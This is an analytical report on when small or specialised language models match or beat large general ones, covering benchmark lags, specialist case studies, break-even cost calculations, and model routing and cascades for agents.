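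Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small open models over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the lines. To decide which models were small enough, Epoch AI assumed that users would compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could then hold about 40 billion parameters and an 8,000-token cache. Reasoning models can need far more cache. Epoch AI estimates that 20,000 tokens take 15 gibibytes, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters.

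Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its list of studies up to October 2026, has no newer measurement for consumer cards, but we can make a rough update from other figures. According to Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on that index. The model was released in August 2026, and its score was within a point of those of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GPT-5.4 reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months before GLM-5.2 did, which means GPT-5.4 reached it in about March. The lag for a 27-billion-parameter model was therefore around five months on this index.

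This estimate depends heavily on one set of tests. Artificial Analysis has since updated its index and now gives Qwen3.8 27B a score of 20 with its most extensive reasoning and 10 without reasoning. The old and new scores aren't comparable, and the lag could be different on the new tests. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. Pateder guesses in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that small models take another 6 to 12 months to catch up in real use.

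The comparison with DeepSeek V4-Pro also exaggerates the savings. Qwen3.8 27B has about one sixty-third as many total parameters, but it uses all of them for every token, while V4-Pro uses about 49 billion. Qwen therefore needs a little more than half as much computation per token. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model averages $3.53 and nearly 29 minutes per index task, and calls it particularly expensive for an open model of its size.

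On easier tasks, a small model may do about as well as a larger one. In a very small test, Tunguz, an investor, tried 25 tasks, such as researching start-ups and summarising articles, and had another model grade the results. Qwen3.8 27B, running on a local machine, tied with DeepSeek V4-Flash in the cloud at 8 out of 9. Qwen used more than twice as many tokens and took 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 for DeepSeek, but many users would accept that delay in exchange for privacy.

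### When is a small model good enough?

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel thinks the model size most people need is "quite a lot smaller than current frontier models". *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares AI with passenger aircraft. In the 1960s, many people expected planes to keep getting faster, but supersonic flight proved too expensive for the time it saved, and today's planes still resemble the Boeing 747. Raffel suspects larger models could similarly stop being worth their rising cost.

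The argument relies partly on progress in small models. Raffel points to reports that recent open models, with the right software around them, can do useful coding on modest consumer hardware and approach the performance of late-2025 frontier models. Raffel also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. This rate is much slower than the densing law's, though the two measure different things.

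Raffel also argues that extra ability may have little value in ordinary use. In one example, Claude Fable fixed a bug with two lines of code after building an entire system for taking screenshots of an app. Raffel thinks that a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better, and that stronger models sometimes just let users be lazy.

But people will pay for convenience. If a programmer's time costs $80 an hour, a larger model that saves 15 minutes of setting up tools is worth up to $20 more for that task. A company would reasonably choose the larger model unless it repeated the task often enough to justify building the tools.

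Software development is also where buyers have spent heavily on strong models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agentic tasks with taking Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and says that open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can now do many of the same tasks. This suggests that buyers don't always need the best model, but it is weak evidence that a small one would be enough, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the same index, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

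Developers on OpenRouter switched to GPT-5.5 even though their average cost per token rose by at least 49%, which is evidence that some buyers value extra ability. It is more direct evidence than Anthropic's revenue, which doesn't show how much buyers spent on its largest models.

Pateder's experience suggests that the answer varies by task. Fable 5 was no better than earlier models at planning a dinner or ordering a burrito bowl, but it was much better at difficult software engineering. As models improve, more tasks stop benefiting from extra ability. Raffel is probably right about a large share of everyday requests, but the most demanding work can still support a market for very large models.

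### Fixed and rising standards

Whether the typical model shrinks or grows depends on how fast users' standards rise. Suppose a job needs a 100-billion-parameter model today, and density doubles every year, which is much slower than Xiao and colleagues estimated. We can express the standard as the size of model that today's methods would need to meet it, and divide by density to find the actual size:

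| Standard | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100 billion | 50 billion | 25 billion | 12.5 billion |
| Doubles every year | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Quadruples every year | 100 billion | 200 billion | 400 billion | 800 billion |

The capability needed to sort customers' emails may hardly change once a model does it reliably. In cybersecurity, the capability needed rises because attackers get better models too, so a defender whose model was good enough last year may need a better one this year. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

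Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argues that an AI company gains little lasting advantage from a fixed level of ability if anyone can run an equally good model at home within a year. The company has to improve its models or offer something else, such as better integration with customers' software. If it makes each new model the default, even users with simple needs may end up using a larger one.

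Some users have a fixed amount of memory rather than a fixed standard of performance. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that could run on a top MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the best score on one version of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47. The best model in 2024 had 70 billion parameters. The best in 2026, DeepSeek V4-Flash, had 284 billion heavily compressed parameters, but a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only one point less. A user with the same amount of memory could therefore get much better results than in 2024 from either a model about four times as large or one less than half the size.

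## Do specialised models outperform general ones at their own tasks?

Small models trained for one task still beat the strongest general models at some tasks, such as extracting facts from text into a fixed format. Purpose-built models also lead on data unlike text, such as weather measurements. But well-known specialised models for finance, medicine and programming fell behind general models within about a year. Published comparisons rarely isolate the effect of specialisation, because the models usually also differ in size, age and prompting.

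### Three specialists that general models overtook

Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT in March 2023. The model had 50 billion parameters and learned from a mixture of financial and general text. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published scores with GPT-4's and with those of small models trained for each task:

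| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone towards a particular subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions that need calculations | 43 | 76 | 61 |

The last row gives accuracy. The others give F1, a score that falls when a model misses correct items or includes wrong ones.

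GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, but it was probably more than 30 times larger. Training BloombergGPT took about 6 × 50 billion parameters × 569 billion tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is over 100 times higher. BloombergGPT also had no post-training in following instructions. OPT-66B, a general model of similar size, is a fairer comparison, and BloombergGPT beat it on all five tasks. Financial training therefore seems to have helped, but less than GPT-4's greater scale and post-training.

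The small models in the last column did better than BloombergGPT on every task and better than GPT-4 on two. The model for finding names used a statistical method that predates large language models. It scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements, but only 17 after training on general text.

Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical material. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared it with GPT-4 on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with a simple prompt containing five examples, and 90.2% with a more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt.

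For each exam question, Medprompt finds the five most similar questions in a training set. It shows these to GPT-4 with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them earlier, keeping only reasoning that reached the right answer. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt takes the most common answer. GPT-4 trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine tests with the simple prompt, but led on eight and tied on the other with Medprompt.

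So the choice of prompt determined which system scored higher. Med-PaLM 2 also used elaborate prompting, with up to 44 calls to the model per question, but the study didn't try Medprompt on it or fine-tune GPT-4 on the same medical data. The two systems also had different underlying models, whose sizes Google and OpenAI had not disclosed. Medprompt used specialist material too, since it drew on each exam's own training questions. Nori's team had found no sign that GPT-4 had memorised the test questions, but couldn't rule it out.

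OpenAI's work on competitive programming allows a cleaner comparison, because the same company built both systems and the specialist started from a known general model. In 2024 OpenAI built o1-ioi for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students, by giving its general reasoning model o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming problems. Engineers also designed a procedure for the contest, in which the system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that produced the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

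*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the specialised o1-ioi model scored 213 points out of 600, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random. OpenAI later ran its more general o3 model on the same problems. OpenAI generated 1,024 attempts per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

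Ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, separate the sources of improvement:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1 with extra programming training | 1,807 |
| The same model with the full contest procedure (o1-ioi) | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1's score, and three-quarters of the gain came from the procedure rather than from changes to the parameters. But o3 scored 1,051 points higher than o1. It had learned some of the engineers' techniques during training, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a fast one.

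OpenAI trained o3 with much more compute than o1, and the version that attempted the IOI problems had newer training data. OpenAI did not report results for o3 with a comparable contest procedure, which might have raised its score further. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model, reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with a similar method of generating, grouping and ranking programs.

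### Specialists that still win on text

Small specialists can beat much newer general models when the task is narrow and examples are plentiful. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things in a text are related, such as a person and their employer. They fine-tuned models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200,000 labelled examples. Across seven general datasets, a model with half a billion parameters averaged an F1 of 83, against 69 for GPT-5.4 and 66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

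The frontier models were at a disadvantage because they received a list of the permitted labels but no examples of how the annotators had applied them, and GPT-5.4 ran without reasoning. The half-billion-parameter model had two examples in its prompt as well as its training. A 3-billion-parameter model with no examples in its prompt still scored 82, so most of the advantage came from fine-tuning. Frontier models might narrow the gap if they were fine-tuned or given a few dozen examples, but the study didn't test either.

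Its results also suggest that size matters less once a model has enough task data. Moving from the half-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 3-billion version made no difference on the general datasets after fine-tuning. Models trained on both general and literary texts did nearly as well as more specialised ones, scoring on average within three points of models trained on only one of the two.

The chip company Exstill reports good results for small specialists in other roles. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, describe models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that share one architecture but have different weights for each job. The 4-billion-parameter version that screens prompts for safety came within one F1 point of the strongest open model for that purpose. A version for financial reasoning outperformed seven open models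 on nine of ten benchmarks. However, Exstill mostly compared its models with others of similar size, so these results give little indication of how they would perform against a frontier model.

### Medicine has produced contradictory results

Two 2026 studies compared general models with clinical tools and reached opposite conclusions. In one, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for doctors. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that they used 500 benchmark questions, graded by AI models, and 100 questions based on physicians' real queries, graded by doctors. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging contaminated benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stood by the study.

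In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The 620 main questions came from doctors who use OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21 points. On a separate public set of questions, OpenEvidence's margin was smaller, at 14 points.

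OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although independent researchers analysed the results. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of the graders already had accounts with the company, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons.

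Feng's team points out that the real queries in the NYU study came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT. Each type of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that type. Doctors may already be choosing sensibly between the two. Adam Rodman, a physician quoted by Spichak, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general model.

OpenEvidence's success may also owe more to its sources and presentation than to specialised parameters. Medical fine-tuning alone has a mixed record. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from clinical practice, found that most medical versions of open models did worse than general ones. It attributes this to outdated base models and training data taken mainly from research papers instead of patient records. According to *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), medical pretraining was important early on because the first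 foundation models were limited in size and computing power.

### General models took over competition mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to attempt that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

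A year later, an advanced version of Google's general Gemini model and an experimental OpenAI reasoning model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The problems differed from the previous year's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, and Google had given Gemini extra mathematical training and some hints about olympiad problems. Still, a single general model did what had previously taken two systems and a human translator. Lean remains useful because a general model can write a formal proof and have Lean check it.

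### Weather, proteins and robots need different outputs

Tokens are an awkward format for many scientific problems. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, has about 37 million parameters and learned from 39 years of global weather records. It divides the world into about 1.04 million grid points and predicts 227 quantities at each, such as temperature and wind at different heights. A single step, covering six hours, contains about 236 million numbers. A ten-day forecast needs 40 steps:

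236 million × 40 ≈ 9.4 billion numbers

If a language model wrote each number in a GraphCast forecast as one token, the forecast would cost about $470,000 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. GraphCast produces the forecast in less than a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures in its main test.

Protein models benefit from an architecture that suits the problem. AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence of amino acids, compares it with related proteins and predicts the position of each atom. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein, so AlphaFold 2 devotes much of its network to relationships between pairs. This helped it learn from only about 170,000 experimentally measured structures. A general model may have been trained on thousands of papers about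 proteins, but that text contains little of the geometric detail.

Robot controllers also have to work quickly. A controller for an arm may need to produce 50 movements a second, each described by about seven numbers. Nesov calculated that a 10-trillion-parameter model would generate 60 tokens a second, which would allow fewer than nine movements a second if the model wrote those numbers as tokens. Physical Intelligence's π0 model avoids this limit by adding a part that produces a series of movements at once. But π0 starts from a general model of images and text with about 3 billion parameters, so robot control already combines general pretraining with specialised weights.

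General models are better suited to calling such systems as tools than to replacing them. An assistant can turn a biologist's question into an amino-acid sequence, run AlphaFold and explain the result. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 similarly uses one model to plan a task and another to control the robot's movements. This may change, because developers can add new types of input and output to general models, as they did with images and sound. But that would require large amounts of suitable data, and many uses would have little need for the rest of the model. The same applies to the payment models from Revolut and Visa, since card transactions are not ordinary text and the banks and card networks keep most of them private.

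### An agent with every tool did not displace the specialists

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) created a small market in which AI agents competed for the right to work on a task. Each agent had a fixed bid and instructions that determined when it offered to act. At every step, the highest bidder of the agents that offered acted and paid its bid to the previous agent to act. An agent could therefore earn money by finishing a task or by leaving it in a state that another agent would pay to continue from. Agents also paid rent. Those that ran out of money disappeared, while the richest produced modified copies of themselves.

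In one experiment, agents answered questions about company filings using four tools, including a search of the US filings database EDGAR and a web search. Each specialist had one tool. The researchers then added a generalist with all four to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single agent. The EDGAR and web-search specialists grew to roughly five to eight agents.

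Qi's team attributes this to how the instructions evolved. The EDGAR specialists gained precise rules, such as checking the fiscal year and not confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. The generalist gained broad advice about breaking down questions, checking sources and keeping accounts consistent. This made it more careful overall, but a specialist was often better suited to the next step.

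All the agents used the same model with frozen parameters and differed only in their prompts, tools and bids. The experiment therefore supports specialised roles, but it did not test specialised weights. A company could build the same arrangement on one general model without fine-tuning. This fits the result for o1-ioi, where the contest procedure contributed three times as much as the extra training.

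The number of surviving agents also doesn't measure quality. On the financial questions, the market of specialists averaged 52.5% across runs, against 45% for a single agent with every tool and 50% for a group of fully equipped agents that shared their experience. On mathematics, the market's best run beat a single unrestricted agent by 57.0% to 51.9%, but its average was 43.9%. The auction rules may also have affected which agents survived. The rules set a new agent's bid just above its competitors' to guarantee it a trial and then never changed it, so bids didn't reflect what an agent had learned about its own value.

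### When does a specialist keep its lead?

A specialist's advantage depends heavily on how often it meets inputs unlike its training data. Suppose it scores F on familiar inputs and R on unfamiliar ones, which make up a share u of the total:

average score = (1 − u) × F + u × R

The test of finding names in financial agreements gives a rough illustration. The small model scored 82.7 with suitable training data and 17.2 with unsuitable data, while GPT-4 scored 56.7. If GPT-4 did equally well on both kinds of input, the small model would stay ahead until about 40% of the inputs were unfamiliar:

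u = (82.7 − 56.7) / (82.7 − 17.2) ≈ 0.40

This is a generous allowance, and many business tasks would stay well within it. However, an average can hide serious mistakes in rare cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents are routine and 100 are unusual. A specialist gets 1% of the routine ones and 40% of the unusual ones wrong, which makes 49 errors. A general model gets 5% of the routine ones and 10% of the unusual ones wrong, which makes 55. The specialist makes fewer errors, but if an error does one unit of harm on a routine document and five on an unusual one, the specialist does 209 units of harm and the general model does 95.

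Fine-tuning can make this problem harder to notice. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) cites research showing that language models often learn superficial patterns in a dataset instead of a rule that works elsewhere. A model that has learned these patterns can score well on test cases from the same source and then fail when the wording changes. Christou and Tsoumakas tested their specialised models only in the domains used for training, so the high scores don't show how the models would handle new kinds of text.

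Specialised models are better suited to stable tasks. A bank that has used the same categories for years can train a specialised model on its old decisions. If the categories change every month, the bank has to relabel examples and retrain that model, whereas with a general model it may only need to edit the prompt.

Many specialists lead only for a limited time because general models keep improving. If a specialist leads by 8 points and general models gain 10 points a year on its task, the lead lasts less than ten months. Its developer can repeat the fine-tuning on a newer base model, but has to keep doing so, and *BRIDGE* suggests that many developers of medical models fell behind. This matters less for easy tasks, because once a specialist gets nearly everything right, a better general model can match it but can't beat it by much.

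A developer that can test answers automatically can build a specialised model more easily, because it can generate many attempts, keep the correct ones and train on them. But when the tests are public, as in programming and mathematics, the leading AI companies can do the same on a much larger scale. A specialised model is safer from this competition when the means of checking answers are private. For example, a bank eventually learns which of its suspicious payments were fraudulent, and it can use those outcomes to retrain its model every month without giving them to a general model's developer.

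## When does a small specialised model pay for itself?

A small specialised model usually costs less per request than a large general one, but its owner has to pay for training data, engineering and servers before saving anything. It pays off mainly on tasks that rarely change and that a company runs a very large number of times. Many companies can get part of the saving without training a model, by sending easy requests to a small general one.

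### The argument for small models inside agents

The best-known argument for small models is in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025). The paper defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 this covered most models under 10 billion parameters.

Most steps in an agent's work, such as choosing a tool or extracting a date, are narrow and repetitive. The developer's instructions already confine the general model to a small part of its abilities, so Belcak's team argues that a small model fine-tuned for those steps would be enough. Fine-tuning can also teach it the one output format the surrounding software expects. Large models would still handle open conversation and difficult reasoning.

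To convert an agent to small models, a developer would log its calls to the large model, remove private data and group similar calls into tasks. The developer would then fine-tune a small model for each task on the logged examples, and repeat the process as usage changed. Belcak's team suggests 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning.

One of two estimates in the paper that have attracted particular attention is that serving a 7-billion-parameter model requires 10 to 30 times less latency, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak's team took this range from a survey and three online articles rather than measuring it. The larger models have 10 to 25 times as many parameters, which is close to the estimated range, so the estimate best fits models that use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't, and it has only seven times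 as many active parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model.

The second estimate is that small specialists could reliably handle 40% to 70% of the model calls in three open-source agents. The figure is 40% for Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60% for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70% for Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. Belcak's team judged which of each agent's uses of its model a specialist could take over, but didn't test this by replacing any calls.

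The authors work at Nvidia, which could profit from either outcome because it sells chips for both data centres and home computers. However, some of the small models and serving tools they cite as evidence are Nvidia's own.

### Objections and later tests

Belcak's team disputes the claim that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. It argues that scaling-law studies keep the architecture constant and leave out fine-tuning, whereas a developer can choose a design that suits a small model, train it for the task and let it reason for longer. The team also expects agents to break hard problems into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little.

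Belcak and colleagues are less confident about economies of scale. A provider can keep a popular general model busy more easily than a company can keep its own specialised model busy, and cost comparisons often leave out the cost of servers and staff. They consider this objection valid and leave the question open, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. They also accept that large models may stay dominant because the industry invested in them first.

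In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on 753 search and coding tasks, and asked experts how long each task takes a person. The smallest model succeeded about 90% as often as the largest on tasks of up to six seconds, but only about 21% as often on tasks of 12.5 to 60 minutes. The larger models didn't consistently use fewer tokens on long tasks, so token savings did not offset their higher price.

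These results are strong evidence against giving a small model an entire long task. Belcak proposes splitting the task up and fine-tuning a model for each part. The Qwen models had no such training, so the results are weaker evidence against that proposal.

Small models do better when they are trained for a single step. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, describes a study in which researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to choose tools for an agent. All three beat the much larger Llama 4 Maverick on requests that needed several tools. Maverick is a general model from 2025, so a current frontier model might have done better. The share of an agent's work that small models can take over therefore depends largely on how much of it developers can split into steps like this one.

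### The break-even volume

A specialist has to save enough on each token to cover its fixed cost:

break-even tokens = fixed cost ÷ (general model's cost per token − specialist's cost per token)

As an illustration, suppose a company spends $50,000 on data, training and testing each time it refreshes its specialist. The general model costs $5.00 per million tokens and the specialist costs $0.50:

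$50,000 ÷ $4.50 per million ≈ 11,100 million tokens

The company needs about 11 billion tokens of work before the next refresh. If it refreshes the model every six months, that is about 61 million tokens a day, or 30,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each.

The result is sensitive to the price of the general model:

| Case | General model, per million tokens | Specialist, per million tokens | Break-even volume |
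|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $5.00 | $0.50 | 11 billion tokens |
| General model 20% cheaper | $4.00 | $0.50 | 14 billion tokens |
| General model falls to a third | $1.67 | $0.50 | 43 billion tokens |
| Both fall to a third | $1.67 | $0.17 | 33 billion tokens |

A 20% cut is realistic, as *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 that far below the previous version in November 2026. The last row shows that cheaper computing raises the break-even volume even when both models benefit equally, because the saving per token shrinks while the cost of engineers and labelled data stays the same.

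Mistakes also have a cost:

saving per request = tokens × difference in cost per token − extra errors per request × cost of an error

At the starting prices, the specialist saves 0.9 cents on a 2,000-token request. If it makes one more mistake per 1,000 requests than the general model, and each mistake costs $5 to fix, the average saving falls to 0.4 cents and the break-even volume rises to 25 billion tokens. At 1.8 extra mistakes per 1,000 requests, the saving disappears. If the general model's price falls to a third of its starting level, even one extra mistake per 1,000 requests means the specialist costs more per request, on average, than the general model.

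Small specialised models are still more accurate than frontier models at some narrow tasks, which can also help them pay for themselves. If a specialised model made one fewer mistake per 1,000 requests than a frontier model, it would break even after only 7 billion tokens.

Airbnb has a small specialised model that easily pays for itself through lower serving costs. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe this classifier, which checks content thousands of times a minute for breaches of the company's policy on transparent pricing. They fine-tuned a Gemma 4 model with about 2 billion effective parameters on hundreds of thousands of examples. This raised its F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902, level with the best proprietary models.

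The classifier runs on a single rented chip, which costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Providers charge for frontier models by the token, and these models were cheaper only below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, or about 22,000 to 43,000 a day. At Airbnb's volume, frontier models would cost about 100 times as much as the chip.

This comparison covers only the cost of serving, so the break-even point is higher once labelling and engineering are included. The gap is much smaller for cheaper hosted models, which would cost nearly five times as much as the chip but were less accurate. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for tasks that are low-volume or change from week to week.

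### What general models gain from scale

Few companies have Airbnb's volume on one task, and a specialised model with too little traffic leaves its hardware idle most of the time. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour and can generate 10 million tokens in that time. Each million tokens costs $0.30 if the chip is always busy, but $3.00 if it is busy only 10% of the time. A provider that serves many industries and time zones can keep its chips busier, because some customers send requests when others are quiet.

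Heavy traffic also allows larger batches. Manohararajah and Thangarasa, whose company is designing a rival chip, measured a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Nvidia's B300. Serving sixteen users at once instead of one cut the energy per token from 994 millijoules to 347. But each user waited about three times as long for each token, so batching helps most when nobody needs an instant answer.

Maintenance costs grow with the number of specialised models. A company with 20 of them needs 20 sets of training data and tests, and if each model costs $50,000 to update, every round of updates would cost $1 million. Each model would also need enough traffic to break even. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, can reduce hardware costs by letting several specialised models share one copy of the base model. But each would still need its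 own data and tests, whereas with a general model the company could start a new task by writing a prompt.

### Speed, privacy and offline use

Remote frontier models are too slow for some jobs, whatever their price. Airbnb's classifier has to return a result within 200 milliseconds because users are waiting to publish. Its median response time was 35 milliseconds, compared with about 900 for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

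The classifier also returns a probability, so Airbnb can set the probability above which it blocks content. GPT-6.1 Sol returned only a verdict, and about 18% of the items it flagged were acceptable. To make the model stricter or more lenient, Airbnb would have had to rewrite the prompt.

Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. Rachel Lee Nabors of the software company Arize pointed out in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) that users of a remote model must send data to another organisation's servers. A local model can also keep working without an internet connection, for example on a ship.

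Privacy and offline use come from running a model locally, whether or not it is specialised. A small general model on a laptop offers both, and a hospital can run a large open-weight model on its own servers. Specialisation matters more when the hardware can hold only a very small model. Airbnb's Gemma model, for instance, was far too inaccurate before fine-tuning.

### How routing and cascades work

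Routing lets a company use several models together. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), a router predicts which models would answer a request acceptably and sends it to the cheapest of them. The savings can be large only if most requests are easy.

A cascade doesn't have to predict the difficulty in advance. The small model answers first, and then a check decides whether to accept the answer. The check might be a software test, a second model acting as a judge or the small model's own confidence. If the answer fails, the large model tries. The average cost is:

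cost per request = small model + check + share escalated × large model

Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per request, the check half a cent and the large model 10 cents. If a quarter of requests escalate to the large model, the average is 4 cents, 60% less than using the large model for everything. If 85% escalate, there is no saving. Users also receive any wrong answers that the check fails to catch.

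A small model's confidence is an unreliable guide to which requests need a large model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested cascades that passed the requests on which the small model was least confident to a large one. With a quarter of requests passed on, the cascades took 28% to 58% less time and used 26% to 63% less energy than the large model alone. Choosing requests by confidence worked better than choosing them at random for reading comprehension and sorting texts by topic. But on a set of harder exam questions, it was not significantly better for two of the three model families.

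Agents add another difficulty because they resend the whole history of a task at every step. *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) cites data from the company Vantage that attribute about 85% of a typical agent session's cost to input tokens. Switching models loses the discount for repeated text, because the new model has to process the whole history again. At $5 per million tokens and a tenth of that for repeated text, a 100,000-token history costs 5 cents with the same model and 50 cents with a new one, so frequent switching can cancel the savings from using a small model.

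### What routing saves in practice

In *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, Tangedipalli and Singh (2026) tested an Nvidia router on 145 agent tasks, such as customer support and investigating software incidents. LangChain, an Nvidia partner that makes tools for building agents, published the results. Each task began on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a general model with 30 billion parameters, and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 for the remaining steps if a third model, which judged every step, rated two in a row as bad.

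| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Router | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

Nemotron handled 93% of the calls, but the 7% that went to Opus made up 68% of the bill. The judge accounted for another 21%. The share of calls that a small model can handle, which Belcak's team estimated, is therefore a poor guide to the saving.

The router's lead of 2.3 points over Nemotron was smaller than the usual variation between runs, about 2.7 points. If we take the averages at face value, the router completed about 3.3 more tasks per run than Nemotron for an extra $2.28, or 68 cents per additional success. Opus alone completed 8.7 more tasks than the router for an extra $8.45, or 97 cents each. The router is therefore the best value only in the narrow range where a failed task costs between 68 and 97 cents. Below that range Nemotron alone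 is better, and above it Opus alone is better. A failed customer-support request could easily cost more than a dollar in staff time, which would justify using Opus for everything.

Tangedipalli and Singh note that their tasks were fairly easy for both models, which left routing little room to help. Other tests also suggest that choosing one suitable model can be about as good as routing. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compared four open-source routers on conversations that required an agent to use tools. One router sent 97% of requests to the same mid-priced model and succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for always using that model. A router that spread requests across three price levels succeeded only 73.0% of the time. In *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), routing produced only one or two more correct answers than always using Anthropic's small Haiku model.

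Routing has done better on tool calls, in which a model uses other software to carry out an action. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) report that Switchcraft, a Microsoft router built for tool calls, cut inference costs by 59%. With a smaller budget, it cut them by 70% and was still more accurate than any single model. *Switchcraft*, another account of the same router, reports a saving of 84%. It also reports that larger models aren't consistently better at using tools, and that some models with low list prices cost more overall because they reason at length.

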